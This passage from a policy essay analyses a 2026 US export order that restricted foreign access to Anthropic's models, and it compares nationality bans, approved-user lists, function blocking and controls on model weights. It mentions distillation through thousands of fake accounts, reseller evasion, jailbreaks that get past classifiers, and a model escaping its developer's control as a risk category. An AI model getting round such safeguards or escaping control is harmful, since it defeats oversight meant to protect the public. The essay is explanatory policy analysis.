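Section 744.22 concerns military intelligence in a specific group of countries, but the order also excluded Canadians and Britons. Commerce has regularly sent "is-informed" letters about chip sales to particular Chinese buyers, but Just Security calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. Commerce's suspicions about SK Telecom might justify limits on some foreign customers, but they are a weak reason to exclude a Canadian engineer who works in San Francisco.

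S&P Global reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the lack of an interagency review to Congress. He said the State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences but don't have to approve is-informed letters. The four House members who wrote to Lutnick in June had asked about a different requirement in the 2018 act, which they described in their letter, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo, as requiring interagency consultation and public notice before Commerce identifies an emerging technology to control. Kessler's answer doesn't settle whether Commerce could skip the consultation and notice by calling its control interim.

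Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June, claiming among other things that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act (MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026)). It dropped the case after the models became available again, so the court did not decide these points. One of Legion's lawyers said that every company building on American AI still "faces the same threat of arbitrary disruption", according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Anthropic chose to negotiate rather than challenge the order in court.

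The order was probably lawful for employees who handled the weights, if the weights count as controlled technology, and probably unlawful for ordinary customers. The order lasted 18 days, while a lawsuit can take months. Even a legally weak order can keep a model off the market for several weeks, because a company facing criminal penalties will usually obey before challenging the order in court.

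### Why Anthropic could not sort its users

A provider typically knows a customer's email address, payment details and approximate location, none of which establishes nationality, let alone immigration status. Under the order, a German with a green card could use Fable in Boston, but a German colleague on a work visa could not. The letter also covered exports to "any destination worldwide", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). If using the model abroad counts as export, an American on holiday in Paris would also have needed a licence.

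Business customers are even harder to screen for foreign users. A bank may have one contract with Anthropic that covers 5,000 programmers, and a software company may build Claude into a product for its own users. Anthropic sees the requests these people send but not their nationalities. To enforce the order, it would have needed its customers to check their own staff and users, and the cloud companies that resell Claude to do the same.

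A proper check would require each person to submit a passport or immigration document, prove that it is theirs, and repeat the process when their visa or job changed. Americans would have to go through it too, since a company can't identify foreigners without checking everyone. After the order, Anthropic changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. The change prepares the company for another such order but does not itself provide a way to verify anyone's nationality.

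Identity checks would do more against distillation than against spying. Anthropic says operators linked to Alibaba used about 25,000 fake accounts for 28.8 million exchanges in 45 days, or about 26 per account per day. If checks had stopped 95% of those accounts, the other 1,250 would each have needed

28,800,000 ÷ (45 × 1,250) = 512 exchanges a day,

or one every three minutes around the clock. Anthropic could find such accounts much more easily. A spy, however, needs only one account. If each attempt has a 5% chance of getting past the check, 20 independent attempts give a 64% chance that at least one succeeds. A spy could also pay an American to open the account, and no document check would detect that.

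### What companies' own bans have achieved

AI companies were turning away Chinese customers long before the June order. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China and refuses businesses with majority Chinese ownership wherever they are. The ownership rule is meant to stop a Chinese company from signing up through a subsidiary in Singapore. It doesn't cover a Singaporean company in which Chinese investors hold 40%, even if they have substantial influence over it.

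The simplest way for foreign users to get around these bans is to buy access from resellers with large networks of false accounts. A front company can also sign a contract under a lawful owner's name and pass the access on.

The bans have not kept out the companies Anthropic most wanted to exclude. US agencies accuse six Chinese developers of distilling American models, and MiniMax was using a new Claude model within a day of its release despite the ban. The Chinese state-sponsored hackers whom Anthropic caught in 2025 had also gained access.

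The bans still have some effect. A Chinese developer that evades them has to pay resellers, cope with sudden account closures and risk being discovered by Anthropic. The bans also make it easier to punish distillation as fraud, because a company that hides its identity behind thousands of false accounts would struggle to claim it was an ordinary customer. Anthropic publishes figures only on the evasion it catches, so outsiders can't tell how many users the bans stop. The bans presumably work best on law-abiding businesses, such as a Chinese power company that would have used Claude to find flaws in its own software.

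Companies could enforce their bans better by sharing what they know, because a reseller that loses its accounts with one provider can move to another. The policy framework that Anthropic published alongside Amodei's June essay proposes a government agency to which developers could report distillation attacks.

### Approved partners in place of a nationality ban

Ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary review of new models. The order directs agencies to build a classified test of models' hacking ability. Reddy writes in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that developers can then ask whether an unreleased model counts as a "covered frontier model". Developers may give the government access up to 30 days before release and help choose "trusted partners" who also get early access.

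The government applied the idea of trusted partners before it had finished the framework. Lutnick's second letter, of 26 June, let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 without a licence to organisations listed in an annex (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026)). The exemption also covered those organisations' foreign employees and Anthropic's own, according to Mayer Brown. After two weeks, the government had largely stopped restricting that model by nationality, and access depended mainly on a person's employer. An Indian engineer at an approved power company, for example, could now use it.

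On the same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned an open launch. The company went along with the request but did not think such a process should become the long-term default, according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). On 8 July, 12 days after the limited launch, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release.

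Officials presented the finished framework to more than a dozen companies at the White House on 4 August. *White House Summons AI Giants to a Closed-Door Meeting* (Gao, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that the Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security led the design of the classified test. No single official was in charge of the framework. It applied only to closed models, and advisers told the companies that the government would not test open-weight models for now.

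That exemption leaves open-weight models, which nobody can recall after release, out of the review. This matters less than it might, because the best open-weight models are Chinese and a voluntary American review would probably not cover them anyway. But an American company with a strong model could avoid the review by publishing the weights, which would make the model harder to control.

The framework was still secret in mid-October. Conner (2026), in the Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions*, writes that outsiders don't know which models it covers or whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release it. Protect Democracy, an American advocacy group, is suing to obtain it (Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*).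 According to Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, large companies have read the framework, but the White House left most open-source developers out of the preview.

Developers could train their models to answer questions they had seen, which is a good reason to keep the test secret. That reason doesn't apply to the rules on who decides, how long a review may take and how a company can appeal.

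### The charge of licensing in practice

The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also by Conner, argues that the framework is voluntary "in name only". According to the paper, the administration now decides, without explicit authority from Congress, what standards a model must meet, who gets early access and when the public can have it. The centre is on the left, but Dean Ball made much the same charge for the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right. He had predicted this outcome when Trump signed the order.

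The government's defence is that the executive order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". A developer can legally release a model without taking part. But when a congressman asked in July how the government could make the next company come forward, Kessler weakened this defence by replying that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models if they did not follow the order's process.

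For large American companies with closed models, the charge is mostly right. OpenAI had just seen the government shut down a competitor's products, so refusing would have been very risky. The delay was short, however, and a formal licensing system could have taken longer. The secrecy is a more serious problem, because a company that loses market access under a normal licensing law can at least read the rules and appeal. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* argues that the executive order continues the administration's preference for governing through broad executive discretion.

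Two competing proposals would set rules by statute instead. Representatives Jay Obernolte, who also signed the June letter to Lutnick, and Lori Trahan introduced the bipartisan FRONTIER Act in July. Anthropic has been circulating a draft of its own, which Politico published on 16 October. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the government could block a model under Anthropic's draft only if all of these conditions held:

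- the risk is foreseeable and imminent;
- it involves more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people;
- it comes from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control;
- the Commerce Department persuades a federal court.

No other agency or official could suspend a model. Independent evaluators would have to notify Commerce within 72 hours if they found an imminent risk, but the company they examined could pay them.

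Safety advocates think the draft is too weak. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objects that evaluators could certify themselves and that the court would decide "without deference" to the evaluators or Commerce. The court would also have to consider how blocking a model would harm its developer and users, but Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the draft doesn't require it to weigh the harm of leaving the model available. Anthropic has promised to rewrite the part that overrides state laws and suggested that later proposals would address some of the other complaints.

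The draft would probably have prevented the June order. Commerce would have had to convince a judge that Amazon's bypass created an imminent risk of a disaster, although Anthropic's tests suggested that weaker models could find the same flaws. The draft would also have made it harder to act on a dangerous jailbreak, since an intelligence service could use one while lawyers prepared their case. In his June essay, Amodei wanted the government to be able to block a model that outside tests showed to be unacceptably risky. The draft sets a much higher bar for blocking a model. That is understandable from a company that had just lost two products because of a letter, but it protects the developer better than the public.

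### Four ways to restrict a model

| Design | Whom it stops | Who gets past it | Whom it burdens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban by nationality | Foreigners who use their own names | Users of false or borrowed accounts; thieves | Customers in allied countries, foreign staff, and everyone who must prove citizenship |
| Approved users only | Everyone not on the list, including Americans who front for a rival | Insiders and intruders at approved organisations; thieves | Small companies, most foreign customers and the public |
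| Dangerous functions blocked for everyone | People of any nationality who want help with an attack | Anyone with a good enough jailbreak; distillers of ordinary skills; thieves | Defenders whose requests look like attacks |
| Controls on weights alone | Companies that would send a copy abroad; foreign staff who need the weights | Everyone who uses the model online; distillers; thieves | Foreign researchers and developers who publish weights |

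A nationality ban is the access restriction least suited to stopping a rival state. Intelligence services are used to working under false identities, while legitimate foreign users, such as a hospital in London, would not lie about who they are and would lose access. The ban would make sense mainly as an emergency measure for a few days, if the government feared an attack and had no more precise option. Even then, a company without identity checks would have to cut off all its users, including Americans.

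A list of approved users is much harder for a rival to get onto, and the provider can watch a few hundred organisations more closely than millions of people. But the list isn't secure. The Discord group that got access to Mythos Preview in April included a contractor, and the administration came to distrust SK Telecom after Anthropic had approved it. A government that controls the list can also favour its friends. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that gives one political party early access before an election and refuses the other.

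Blocking dangerous functions for everyone lets foreign customers keep using the model for other purposes, but someone has to decide which functions are dangerous. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes between controlling a model only if it gives an adversary a new ability and controlling any sensitive ability, even one that other models have. The first rule requires up-to-date knowledge of every rival model, so officials may drift towards the second because it is easier to apply. In Fable's case, the second rule would mean blocking code review that a free Chinese model can do.

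Anthropic already combines the last two approaches, since Fable blocks dangerous functions for the public and Mythos provides them to approved users. Adding a nationality ban would mostly take ordinary functions away from foreigners. Rivals who could get past Fable's classifiers could probably get past the ban too.

Controls on weights have the firmest legal basis and would not restrict paying customers. China's draft similarly exempts use through an API. Controls on weights would not address jailbreaks or distillation. They would also be hard to enforce for published weights because, as Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, developers lose control of a model once people have downloaded it. American courts have not settled whether weights count as speech. However they rule, Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating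 AI Model Weights*, recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system.

Controls on model weights prevent theft only if they also require companies to guard the weights, because thieves don't apply for licences. The government could, for example, require a company to limit how many employees can copy a model and how fast data can leave its servers. Foreign customers would not notice such a rule, and it would also protect models that are never sold.
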